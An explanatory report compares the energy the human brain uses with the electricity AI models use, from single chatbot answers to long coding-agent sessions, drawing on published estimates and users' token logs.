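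Researchers disagree about how the brain's glucose use changes in adulthood. PET studies have found that it starts to fall as early as age 20, and that almost all of the drop is in glucose the brain uses without burning it. Duffy and colleagues found no such change in blood samples from people aged 19 to 45. But their volunteers were 26 on average, and they measured the ratio of oxygen to glucose, not total watts, so they can't rule out a fall in the total. Even if the PET studies are right, the energy the brain gets from burning glucose changes little in those years.

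### Signalling and upkeep

Neurons send signals by letting charged atoms, mostly sodium, flow in through their outer membranes. They then use ATP, a molecule that cells make from glucose and oxygen to carry energy, to pump the sodium back out. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called an action potential travels down its output fibre to junctions called synapses, where the neuron releases chemicals that let sodium into the next one. Even a silent neuron has to keep pumping to hold its resting voltage, and every cell also uses energy to replace its worn-out parts.

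Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy each step of signalling uses in rodents. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, while white matter is mainly long-distance fibres. Jamadar and colleagues summarise later budgets for human tissue. The percentages don't all add up to 100 because of rounding.

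| Share of energy | Rodent grey matter (2001) | Human grey matter | Human white matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| Other signalling, mostly at synapses | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Holding the resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 58% |
| Housekeeping | not included | 11% | 24% |

The estimated share of energy used for action potentials fell because the 2001 budget relied on measurements from squid. *Synapses* explains that sodium and potassium flow in opposite directions during an action potential, and that the squid's giant nerve fibres waste energy because the two flows overlap for longer than in mammalian neurons. Later measurements in mammals found that only about 25% more sodium enters than the theoretical minimum. The budget may change again, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* warns that current versions may underestimate the energy used to recycle the packets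 that hold signalling chemicals.

Upkeep is the hardest part of the brain's energy use to measure. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016), Engl, Jolivet and colleagues blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal scaffolding took 25% and 22% of the slices' oxygen, and making fats took 18%. Those shares are far above the 11% for housekeeping in the human budget, though a growing brain probably uses more energy for construction than an adult one. Engl and colleagues estimate that only about half of the whole brain's energy goes directly to processing information.

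Attwell and Laughlin also calculated that if every cortical neuron fired one more action potential a second, oxygen use would rise by 145 millilitres per 100 grams of grey matter per hour. That is about 0.8 watts per 100 grams, more than half of what 100 grams of human brain uses on average. Their figure is for rodents, whose neurons are more densely packed, but it suggests why a brain can't fire faster everywhere when a person concentrates.

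### The 0.1-watt estimate

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for communication. Computation here includes only the work a neuron does in adding up its inputs until it fires. Communication is the work of passing the result on through action potentials and the release of signalling chemicals.

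Both figures are in watts of ATP, and cells lose roughly half of the energy in glucose as heat when they use it to make ATP. So 0.1 watts of computation takes about 0.2 watts of glucose, which is the figure to compare with the brain's 20 watts.

Comparing the 0.1 watts the cortex uses for computation with an AI chip's full electricity use overstates the brain's advantage, because much of the chip's electricity goes to moving numbers between memory and processor. The cortex also has to communicate to do a task like writing a sentence, so a fairer comparison would count both its computation and its communication, which together use 3.6 watts of ATP, or about 7 watts of glucose.

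### What hard thinking adds

The brain uses nearly the same amount of energy for concentrating as for staring out of a window, although concentrating feels much more tiring. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking adds about 5%, or 1 watt, to the brain's energy use.

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* presents the 5% increase in the brain's energy use during thinking as the result of Jamadar and colleagues' analysis of brain-scan studies. Their review covers many such studies, on vision, touch, memory and language, but does not pool them into an average. For the 5%, it cites a 2010 article by the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle, who later put the increase at "often less than 5%" in *The restless brain* (2015). *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* also gives a typical maximum of 5%, with four references. Raichle wrote or co-wrote three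 of them, and the fourth is the review by Jamadar and colleagues. The figure may well be right, but it has less independent support than the number of citations suggests.

Few researchers have measured the whole brain's energy use during a task. In the 1950s, Sokoloff, Kety and colleagues took blood samples from people doing mental arithmetic and found that the brain's oxygen use didn't change. Later results range from no significant change to a rise of about 10%, which Roland and colleagues reported in 1987. Simon Laughlin, who worked on the 2001 energy budget, put the maximum increase at about 8% in an interview with Richardson (2019) for *Ask an Expert*.

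The largest figure is well above that range. Volkow, Fowler and colleagues (2008), in *Methylphenidate Decreased the Amount of Glucose Needed by the Brain*, scanned 23 healthy adults at rest and while they did calculations. Whole-brain glucose use rose by 21% during the task, and by 11% when the volunteers had taken methylphenidate (Ritalin). A 21% rise would be about 4 watts.

But Volkow and colleagues measured glucose, and extra glucose doesn't always mean much extra energy. *Polarographic Electrode Measures of Cerebral Tissue Oxygenation* describes experiments from the 1980s in which Raichle and Peter Fox scanned people who were looking at patterns or feeling vibrations. Blood flow to the relevant brain region rose by 29% for touch and 50% for vision, and in the vision experiment glucose use rose about as much as blood flow. Oxygen use barely changed. A cell gets 30 to 32 molecules of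 ATP from a molecule of glucose when it burns it fully, which requires oxygen, and only two when it doesn't. If a region takes in 50% more glucose but only 5% more oxygen, its ATP supply rises by about 8%. The 21% rise in glucose use may therefore correspond to a much smaller rise in energy.

The brain's total energy use changes little even when one region works harder. Regional oxygen and glucose use rarely changes by more than 25%, and if a tenth of the brain uses 25% more energy, the whole brain uses only 2.5% more. Other regions also become less active. Raichle recounts that his colleague Gordon Shulman combined nine PET studies of 134 people and found that the same group of areas did so across a variety of demanding tasks. These areas, now called the default mode network, are most active when people daydream, remember or plan.

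A task's difficulty has surprisingly little effect on how much energy the brain uses. Jamadar and colleagues describe an experiment in which most of the change in energy use came when people started the task, and harder versions added only a little more. The biggest increases come when people learn a completely new skill, and they can disappear with practice, so a professional doing familiar work probably uses less extra energy than a beginner.

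Whole-body measurements are consistent with a small increase but can't determine its size. In the laboratory, professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting at rest, despite the popular story that players burn 6,000 calories a day during tournaments. But the body uses about 100 watts, so an extra watt would be hard to detect, and even 4 extra watts would be easy to miss.

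### The other 19 watts

If thinking adds only 1 watt, counting just that watt as the energy a task uses leaves out the other 19, which the brain uses whether or not it is doing the task. Someone who stops doing a crossword and stares at the wall saves almost no energy, because their neurons keep firing. The neurons may have to, since some spontaneous firing seems to prevent a build-up of toxic oxygen compounds. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that most of the brain's energy goes on managing the body and dealing with a complicated environment.

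Raichle instead concludes from the same small increase that ongoing activity is most of what the brain does, including when someone perceives or understands something. About ten billion bits of information a second reach the retina, but only about 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex, so the brain has to fill in the rest from existing knowledge. Someone reading a contract relies on that background activity to recognise the words and remember what a clause means. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that a quieter brain would use less energy but would be slow to start a task.

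Subtracting the brain's energy use at rest from its energy use during a task also misattributes some of the task's energy use to rest. After volunteers finished a card-sorting test, their brains kept taking in extra glucose relative to oxygen. Blazey and colleagues describe another experiment in which one brain area was still leaving extra glucose unburned hours after people had learned a sequence of movements, and the effect was larger in those who had learned better. If the brain uses this glucose to strengthen new connections, some of the energy used for learning is spent during periods that researchers would count as rest.

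Raichle's argument doesn't justify attributing all 19 watts to reading the contract, however. The patterns of resting activity he describes continue during sleep and under anaesthesia, when a person isn't reading. During the task the brain also regulates the heartbeat, holds the body upright and monitors background sounds. The same neurons and blood vessels often serve several of these purposes, so no measurement can determine how many of the 19 watts belong to each.

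The better reason to count the whole brain's energy use is that demanding work keeps the brain from doing other demanding work at the same time. A lawyer who spends an hour on one contract can't read a second one in that hour, even though the lawyer's brain still regulates body temperature. The AI's energy figure also covers the whole model, including the parts that a question doesn't need. A model answering a chemistry question still fetches many numbers unrelated to chemistry from memory.

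The argument for attributing all of the brain's 20 watts to a task is weaker when the task takes only part of someone's attention. A person who dictates a shopping list while driving is using one brain for both, so counting all 20 watts toward the list overstates its energy. The 1-watt figure is right for the narrower question of how much more food a person needs to think instead of daydreaming, and the answer is hardly any.

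### Values for 0.1, 1 and 20 watts

The last column of this table shows how long a brain would take to use 0.3 Wh, the energy of an ordinary chatbot answer, if the value in that row were the right one to count.

| Brain power | What it counts | Likely range | Time to use 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | Whole brain | 16 to 20 W on average; about 12 to 20 W for most individuals | 54 seconds |
| 1 W | Extra energy above rest | 0 to 2 W; one study implies 4 W | 18 minutes |
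| 0.1 W | Computing in the cortex | About 0.2 W as glucose; no measured range | 3 hours |

The 20-watt value is the most certain, because blood samples and scans give the same result to within about a fifth. The 1-watt value could easily be twice as high or close to zero, and it probably varies with the task and how practised the person is. The 0.1-watt value is the least certain. Levy and Calvert calculated it from estimates of what neurons and synapses do, and nobody can measure it directly in a living person. A broader definition of computation than theirs would also give a larger number.

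## How much energy a model uses, from one answer to a long agent run

A brain draws about 20 watts whatever it is doing, so the energy it uses on a task depends almost entirely on how long the task takes. A model's energy use depends on how many tokens it processes and how busy its server is, both of which vary widely. An ordinary chatbot answer takes about 0.3 Wh. A long session with a coding agent can take 600 Wh, as much as a brain uses in 30 hours.

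### Working out the energy for one answer

Outsiders can't put a meter on an AI company's servers, but anyone who knows how much power a server draws and how fast it produces tokens can estimate the energy for an answer:

energy per answer = (server power ÷ tokens per second) × tokens in the answer × data-centre overhead × idle factor

Joules per token is power divided by the tokens per second the server produces for all its users together. That total rate is many times the speed any one user sees. Data-centre overhead is the total electricity entering the building divided by the electricity reaching the computers. The idle factor adds the energy used by idle machines.

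Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a 500-token answer shows how to fill in the formula when a company publishes none of the numbers. The researchers assumed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters for each token and does two arithmetic operations with each parameter, or 200 billion operations per token. An H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second, but they assumed it reaches only 10% of that speed when answering questions, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At that speed, one chip produces about 500 tokens a second, and a server with eight chips produces about 4,000.

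Nvidia's eight-chip server draws at most 10,200 watts. The researchers took 70% of the maximum as a typical average, which is about 7,100 watts, and their allowance for the rest of the building works out to an overhead of about 1.18. So:

- 7,100 W ÷ 4,000 tokens per second = 1.8 J per token
- 1.8 J × 500 tokens = 900 J
- 900 J × 1.18 = about 1,060 J, or 0.3 Wh

This figure leaves out the energy used by idle machines. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts that at about 12% of the energy used by busy ones. Adding 12% would raise the energy for the answer to 0.33 Wh.

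The estimate depends most on the assumption that the chips run at 10% of full speed. At full speed, the same answer would take only 0.04 Wh. Epoch AI's researchers checked the 10% against the price of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that many companies sell access to. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so producing a million tokens at full speed would cost 22 cents. The companies charged $3.50 on average, which implies that their chips ran at about 6% of full speed if they made no profit, and faster if they made some. That fits 10% reasonably well. With different assumptions about the model's size, the length of the answer and the speed of the chips, the researchers got results from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

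### Why busy chips use less energy per token

Batching divides the fixed energy needed to fetch the model from memory among more users. The chip draws more power as the batch grows, but the number of tokens it produces per second rises faster, so the energy per token falls. Each added user saves less as the chip's arithmetic units fill up, and after that adding users hardly helps.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 open models, including image and video generators, on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. Larger batches cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its level in smaller batches. Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token when a single B200 answered 128 chat requests at once and 0.151 joules when it answered 512. Each user's text arrives more slowly in a larger batch, so a company that promises quick replies has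 to use smaller batches and more energy per token.

Memory also limits the size of a batch. Besides the model itself, the chip has to hold stored results for every token in every user's conversation, so fewer long conversations fit. When Chung and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B hard problems and let it reason, its answers grew from 627 tokens to 7,035 on average, and only 128 of them fit on the chip at once. Energy per token doubled to 0.312 joules. Because the answers were also 11 times as long, the energy per answer rose 23-fold, from 95 joules to 2,192.

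Benchmarks that serve one request at a time therefore give much higher figures than a busy service would. In 2022, researchers measured about 4 Wh per answer for BLOOM, an open model similar in size to GPT-4o, on a lightly used research system without batching. Elsworth and colleagues found that measurements of another open model, Llama 3.1 70B, ranged from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per answer. Some of that gap comes from counting different equipment, but a large part comes from batch size. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that figures based on unrealistic conditions like these are 4 to 20 times too high for a large commercial service.

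### What the main estimates agree on

Elsworth and colleagues work at Google, so they could measure quantities that others have to assume. They recorded the power supplied to every machine that worked for the Gemini app, including those running small supporting models that sort and check questions. They included the energy used while machines stood idle, multiplied the total by the overhead of Google's data centres, and divided by the number of questions over at least a day. They got 0.24 Wh for the median text question in May 2025. This figure excludes training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

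The other estimates come from calculations or from tests on open models.

| Estimate | Tokens in the answer | What it counts | Energy per answer | Energy per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | Not published | Whole data centre, with idle machines | 0.24 Wh | Unknown |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 500 | Servers and overhead | 0.3 Wh | 0.6 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary answer | 300 | Servers and overhead | 0.31 Wh | 1.0 Wh |
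| Oviedo and colleagues, long answer | 5,000 | Servers and overhead | 3.91 Wh | 0.8 Wh |
| Chung and colleagues, chat | 717 | Chips only | 0.05 Wh | 0.07 Wh |
| Chung and colleagues, reasoning | 6,988 | Chips only | 1.3 Wh | 0.18 Wh |

The estimates for an ordinary answer from a large commercial model all lie between 0.24 and 0.31 Wh, but they are less certain than this agreement suggests. Oviedo and colleagues modelled systems with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers, and the middle half of their results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh for an ordinary answer and from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh for a long one. Epoch AI's estimate is also for a longer answer than Oviedo and colleagues' estimate, so the two differ by a factor of 1.7 in energy per token, and their totals match partly by luck.

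Chung and colleagues' chat figure is far lower than the rest. Their figures cover only the chips. Multiplying by 1.72, Google's ratio of whole-data-centre energy to chip energy, gives 0.09 Wh for chat and 2.2 Wh for reasoning, but the chat figure is still only about a third of the other estimates for an ordinary answer. Their averages include models as small as 8 billion parameters, run on the newer chip with the settings that use the least energy. These averages show how low energy use can go for open models, and a company running a much larger model with fast replies will use more.

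The studies also disagree about long answers. Chung and colleagues found that reasoning took 10 times as many tokens as chat and 25 times as much energy, because fewer long answers fit on a chip at once. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that answers 15 times as long took only 13 times the energy. If energy per token doubled with long answers, as it did for Qwen 3 32B, the long answer in Oviedo and colleagues' calculation would take nearly 10 Wh instead of 3.91. Chung and colleagues measured the effect directly, but on one server at a time, and a large service has more ways to spread long answers across its chips. An estimate of 4 Wh for a long reasoning answer could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

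### The trouble with the median

Google's 0.24 Wh is an unusual median because it is one model's average, which mixes that model's short and long questions together. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per question for each model behind the Gemini app and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted questions up the ranking until they reached half of the total, and reported the average for the model at that point.

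They chose the median because a small share of questions uses a great deal of energy. Some of these questions involve very long texts, and others go to models with so few users that their chips run well below capacity. A few of them can change the mean a lot from one day to the next, so the median better reflects the energy a typical question uses.

The median is a poor guide to total energy use, though. Estimating the electricity needed for a billion questions requires the mean, which Google hasn't published. The two could differ widely. If one question in ten gets a long answer, Oviedo and colleagues' figures give a mean of 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.67 Wh, more than twice the figure for an ordinary answer, while the median hardly changes.

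Software developer Simon Couch points out in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that neither Google nor Altman gave the number of tokens in a typical question or answer, so nobody can scale their figures up to a longer task. Altman also didn't describe a method.

### What the companies still keep to themselves

The companies have disclosed little since then. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use by 29 September 2026. That day the research and advisory firm Sustainable AI Group published its own estimates. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap News that he hoped any company that thought they were wrong would "prove it with some actual data".

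Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* is based on more than 2,400 test runs of open models on known hardware. The researchers infer each closed model's energy use from that of the open models that perform most like it. They estimate that large models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol use nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller Haiku and Terra. The comparison gives every model the same number of tokens, so it doesn't account for some models writing far more than others to do the same job. It also assumes a data-centre overhead of 1.45 by default, which makes the figures a third higher than they would be with Google's overhead of 1.09.

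The method can't show whether a company has found a way to run its models using less energy than anyone needs to run an open one. If a company has, the estimates for its models are too high.

### Fresh, cached and output tokens

The per-answer figures are a poor guide to the energy agents use, because agents process far more text. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models fix 500 real software bugs, four times each. On average, a fix took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input.

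Couch found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user types anything. When the agent opens a file or runs a command, it sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. One message from Couch typically sets off five or ten of these requests.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 400 at each step. After 24 steps the conversation is less than 30,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 590,000 tokens because it processes the whole conversation again at each step. Since the conversation keeps growing, an agent that runs for twice as many steps can use much more than twice as many tokens.

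Doing all that work from scratch would be very wasteful, so the server keeps the results of processing each piece of text and reuses them at the next step. AI companies charge for four types of token:

- Fresh input is text the model processes for the first time.
- Cache writes are fresh input whose results the server stores for later.
- Cached reads are text whose stored results the server reuses.
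- Output is the text the model writes.

Output takes the most energy per token. A model can process the tokens of a question all at once, but it has to write an answer one token at a time, with another pass through its parameters for each. Cached reads take the least, since most of the computation has already been done. They still use some energy because the chip has to keep the stored results in memory and read them for every token it writes.

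### A 41 Wh coding session

Couch had exact token counts for his own sessions because Claude Code saves them on the user's computer. His median session had 592,439 tokens and 24 requests, only five of which he had typed. He did not know the energy per token, so he worked it out from Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's prices.

Epoch AI estimated that a question of 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages of text, with an ordinary answer of 530 tokens takes 40 Wh. Couch assumed that the energy per token is proportional to Anthropic's price. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so the 530 output tokens count as 2,650 input tokens, for a total of 102,650. Dividing 40 Wh by that total gives about 390 Wh per million input tokens. The energy per token for the other types follows from their prices.

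| Type of token | Price compared with fresh input | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1 | 390 Wh |
| Cache write | 1.25 | 490 Wh |
| Cached read | 0.1 | 39 Wh |
| Output | 5 | 1,950 Wh |

By these figures, the median session uses 41 Wh, about as much as 138 ordinary chatbot answers or a brain over two hours. It would still have used 23 Wh if every token had been a cached read. The other 18 Wh come from the much smaller amounts of new text and output.

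Couch calls this "napkin math", and he deliberately chose a high starting point. The requests in his median session averaged about 25,000 tokens, well short of 100,000. Epoch AI also estimates 2.5 Wh for a 10,000-token question, which gives about 200 Wh per million input tokens. Using that rate would halve every figure in the table and reduce the session to 21 Wh. But the estimates are for GPT-4o, and Couch mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, which he thinks is probably a larger model.

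Prices are only a rough guide to energy, because companies set them for commercial reasons. Couch mentions an analysis that found output takes about 15 times as much computing as input when the text is a few thousand tokens long, and the ratio shrinks as the text gets longer.

The median session is also a poor guide to daily energy use. Couch estimates that his agents use 1,300 Wh on a median day, as much as 32 median sessions. He runs two or three agents at a time for a few hours, so a few long sessions probably account for most of the total.

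### An eight-week log

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who works for the payments company Stripe, did a similar calculation on a much larger scale in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. From 31 May to 25 July 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. Cached reads made up 96% of the tokens, and text the model wrote made up 0.4%.

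His central estimate is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh for each prompt he typed. Counting the prompts as ordinary chatbot questions would have given 0.3 kWh for the whole eight weeks.

He took the energy per token from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by Bistline and colleagues for Watershed, a company that helps businesses measure their emissions. They propose 320 Wh per million input tokens and 960 Wh per million output tokens for a large cloud company, plus 10% for overhead. They derived these factors from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh by assuming that the median question and answer total about 500 tokens, since Google doesn't give a token count, and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token.

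The factors match 0.24 Wh exactly if 375 of the 500 tokens are input and 125 are output. But Google's figure already includes overhead, so adding another 10% seems to count it twice, though this error is small compared with the others.

Hausfather followed the companies' pricing and assumed that a cached read takes a tenth of the energy of fresh input. Using his rounded percentages, the calculation comes out like this:

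| Type of token | Tokens | Energy per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached reads | 3,072 million | 32 Wh | 98 kWh |
| New text (fresh input and cache writes) | 115 million | 320 Wh | 37 kWh |
| Output | 13 million | 960 Wh | 12 kWh |
| Total | 3,200 million | | 147 kWh |
| Total with overhead of 1.10 | | | 162 kWh |

Cached reads use two thirds of the energy, so the result depends mostly on how much energy a cached read takes compared with fresh input, which nobody outside the companies knows. Hausfather tried 1% and 25% instead of 10%. In this table, those values give about 65 and 325 kWh, close to his published range of 70 to 330 kWh. Couch's factors, applied to the same tokens, give about 200 kWh.

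Bistline and colleagues acknowledge that fixed factors like these, when derived from a short question, tend to be too low for an agent with a long conversation. Each output token takes more energy when the conversation before it is longer, and each input token takes more energy to process when the input is longer.

Token counts can also be wrong. Claude Code's log repeats the token count of each response on several lines, and adding up every line would have more than doubled Hausfather's total. When he asked Claude to analyse the files, it did double the total, because every file was stored twice. He noticed the error only because the numbers seemed too high.

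Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's. He doesn't think either estimate is wrong. His sessions included large data analyses in which several agents worked at once, and the median session processed around ten million tokens, about 17 times as many as Couch's. The two estimates of energy per token are nearly the same.

Hausfather also cites Bistline and colleagues for a range of 50 to 500 Wh for a task in which an agent makes 5 to 50 requests. They calculated that range from Google's chat figure and a benchmark in which reasoning models used about 30 times as much energy as ordinary ones, rather than by measuring agents. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 30 gives about 7 Wh per request, so 5 to 50 requests take about 36 to 360 Wh. The logs are better evidence because at least their token counts are real.

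### Why two runs of the same task differ

We couldn't predict how much energy an agent will need for a task even if we knew the exact energy per token, because the number of tokens varies between runs. Bai and colleagues found that the largest of four runs on the same bug typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

Using more tokens didn't reliably improve results. Success was highest in runs with moderate token use and levelled off beyond that. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The models also used more tokens on bugs that none of them could fix than on bugs they could all fix, because they seldom detected that they were making no progress. Energy per success, which includes the energy used in failed runs, can therefore be much higher than the energy of a typical successful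 run.

Energy use also depends on the model. On the same bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. At the rate in Hausfather's log, that is an extra 80 Wh per bug, or what a brain uses in four hours.

The most important result for comparisons with people is that experienced developers' estimates of how long each bug would take to fix only weakly predicted the agents' token use. Of the bugs that developers expected to fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug in the group they expected to take over an hour, while 11.1% of the bugs in the longer group took fewer tokens than the average bug in the quick group. A task that takes a person four times as long doesn't necessarily take an agent four times the energy, so a comparison needs token counts from the task itself.

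### Two conversion factors for agent work

Few published studies of agents report energy use, but many report tokens or cost, so it helps to be able to convert these into watt-hours.

Couch's median session works out to 69 Wh per million tokens (41 Wh ÷ 0.592 million tokens), and Hausfather's log to 53 Wh per million (170,000 Wh ÷ 3,200 million tokens). A fair working figure for agent work is 50 to 70 Wh per million tokens.

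Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o and Hausfather from Google's measurement, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both assumed that a cached read takes a tenth of the energy of fresh input. If that assumption is wrong, both estimates are off in the same direction. Hausfather's full range, from 70 to 330 kWh, corresponds to about 20 to 100 Wh per million tokens.

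The factor works only when cached reads make up nearly all of the tokens, as they do in long agent runs. An ordinary chatbot exchange uses around 450 Wh per million tokens because so much of it is new text or output. The token count also has to include tokens again each time the model rereads them. Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that puts an agent session of 100,000 tokens at 459 Wh, which looks about 70 times too high unless 100,000 is the length of the conversation and the agent reread it many times.

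The other factor is energy per dollar. Couch spent about $17.50 a day at Anthropic's list prices and used about 1,300 Wh, or roughly 75 Wh per dollar. This ratio follows from his assumption that each token type's energy is proportional to its price. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million fresh input tokens in January 2026, and he assigned those tokens 390 Wh, so every type comes out at about 78 Wh per dollar.

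Two rough checks suggest that the figure is about right. Couch multiplied it by Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion and got an average power of 85 megawatts. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, had put the power that Anthropic uses to answer requests at more than 80 megawatts, which rules out a much lower figure but not a higher one. The other check uses Bistline and colleagues' example of a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Using their energy factors, its tokens would take about 9,300 kWh, or 93 Wh per dollar.

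Both conversion factors go out of date quickly. Newer chips usually use less energy for the same work. In Chung and colleagues' tests of language models, the B200 typically used 35% less than the H100 at matched speeds, though in some cases it used more. Better caching would lower the energy per token further, while longer conversations would raise it.

Moving from a large model to a small one greatly reduces energy use per token but leaves energy use per dollar about the same. Opus 4.5 cost five times as much per token as Haiku 4.5, and Sustainable AI Group estimates that large models use nearly four times as much energy as small ones. For a study that reports both its model and its cost, energy per dollar is probably the safer factor to use.

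Estimates of energy use per dollar are very sensitive to pricing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 75 Wh of electricity costs less than a cent, so a company can halve its prices without changing how much energy it uses. Each dollar would then correspond to twice as much energy. Subscriptions cause a similar problem, because a heavy user on a monthly plan can get far more tokens per dollar than the list price implies.

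More recently, the software developer Hadley Wickham also converted spending into energy, in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (2026). Wickham started from the power of a server that could run the open model Kimi K3. Its eight Nvidia GB300 chips draw about 11.2 kilowatts at full load, and the rest of the machine draws another 1.5. From this, Wickham calculated the energy per token and then per dollar, and applied the result to nearly $6,000 of spending on several models over six months. At Couch's 75 Wh per dollar, the same spending would come to about 450 kWh, or 2.5 kWh a day, close to the 3.0 kWh a day in Hausfather's log. But Couch's factor uses January prices, so anyone applying it to later spending should first recalculate it by dividing the energy per million tokens by the current price.

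## Comparisons on short tasks: words, pages and programming problems

Published comparisons on short tasks cover speaking a word, writing a page, drawing a picture, solving a programming problem and playing a board game. Their results range from the AI using 50,000 times as much energy as the person to the person using thousands of times as much as the AI. Much of that spread disappears when every comparison counts the whole brain's 20 watts and the data-centre electricity that runs the model.

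A reasonable figure for an ordinary answer from a large commercial model is 0.8 Wh per 1,000 tokens written, or 3.8 joules per word at 0.75 words per token. This is between Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh and Oviedo and colleagues' 1.0 Wh, and it agrees with Bahi's middle estimate of 0.34 Wh for a short answer.

### Words

Olin-Ammentorp estimated the energy a brain uses per word from how fast people talk. The median rate in conversation is about 200 words a minute, and most people speak at between 100 and 300. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, so each word takes 6 joules at the median rate, 12 for a slow speaker and 4 for a fast one. For comparison, he took the measured energy per token of 12 open models from a public benchmark and doubled it, assuming that a word averages two tokens. The models used less energy per word than people did, and the difference was statistically significant.

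The significance test adds little, because he derived the spread of human values from an assumed bell curve of speaking rates. It can show that the two sets of estimates differ, but not that speaking is the right human activity for the comparison.

Two of his choices also bias the comparison in opposite directions. He assumed two tokens per word, 50% more than Epoch AI's 1.33, which makes the models look less efficient. He also used a benchmark that measures only the chips' energy, which makes the models look more efficient, since Google's figures suggest that a whole data centre uses 1.72 times as much. Chung and colleagues, who produced the benchmark, have since measured an average of 184 joules for a chat answer of 717 tokens. Applying both corrections to that measurement gives 0.59 joules per word, about a tenth of what the speaker uses. A large commercial model uses 3.8 joules per word,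 so the speaker uses only 1.6 times as much.

Olin-Ammentorp's main caveat is batching. He models the energy per token as

energy per token = (*m* × *b* + *k*) ÷ *b*

where *b* is the number of requests the chip handles at once, *k* is the fixed energy of moving the model out of memory, and *m* is the energy each extra request adds. Without the three- to fivefold saving that Chung and colleagues measured for large batches, the open models would use 1.8 to 2.9 joules per word, which is still less than a speaker. The large commercial model would use 11 to 19 joules, which is more. So for large models, whether the AI or the speaker uses less energy depends on how busy the service is.

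Small models can be energy-efficient without batching. *The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models*, by Carlos Baquero of the University of Porto in Communications of the ACM, describes running Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an Apple M3 computer with no other users sharing the chip. The model wrote a 250-word essay in 20 seconds and used less than 200 joules, or less than 0.8 joules per word. These figures don't measure the essay's quality.

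Olin-Ammentorp also concedes that his comparison treats language as a necessary basis for effective thought. This assumption is doubtful for a surgeon or a chess player. Even when the task is entirely verbal, the comparison is flawed because some words take far more thought than others. Someone reading a novel aloud at 200 words a minute uses 6 joules per word. A novelist writing 300 words an hour uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much, to produce the same text.

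Models also use more energy per visible word when they reason before answering. If the user sees only 400 words of Oviedo and colleagues' 3.91 Wh reasoning answer, each visible word takes 35 joules, about six times what a speaker uses. Joules per word is therefore a fair comparison between a brain and a model only when the words serve the same purpose. In casual conversation, the evidence suggests that a large commercial model uses roughly as much energy per word as a person, and small open models use much less.

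### Pages

A page is a better unit of comparison than a word because a reader can judge whether a page is good enough. Neither of the two best-known studies had anyone judge this.

Tomlinson and colleagues defined a page as 250 words, which takes 50 minutes to write at Mark Twain's 300 words an hour. They attributed about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide to the writer, based on a share of an average American's annual emissions, and 2.2 grams to a ChatGPT query. They reported that the writer emitted 1,100 times as much, but 1,400 divided by 2.2 is about 640. They may have assumed that one query writes more than a page.

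Elsewhere, the paper equates 4.5 Wh with 1.9 grams, so the 0.38 grams it attributes to running ChatGPT for one query is about 0.9 Wh. A brain uses 16.7 Wh in 50 minutes, about 18 times as much. The 0.38 grams came from an informal online estimate made when ChatGPT was new, so this ratio is only of historical interest.

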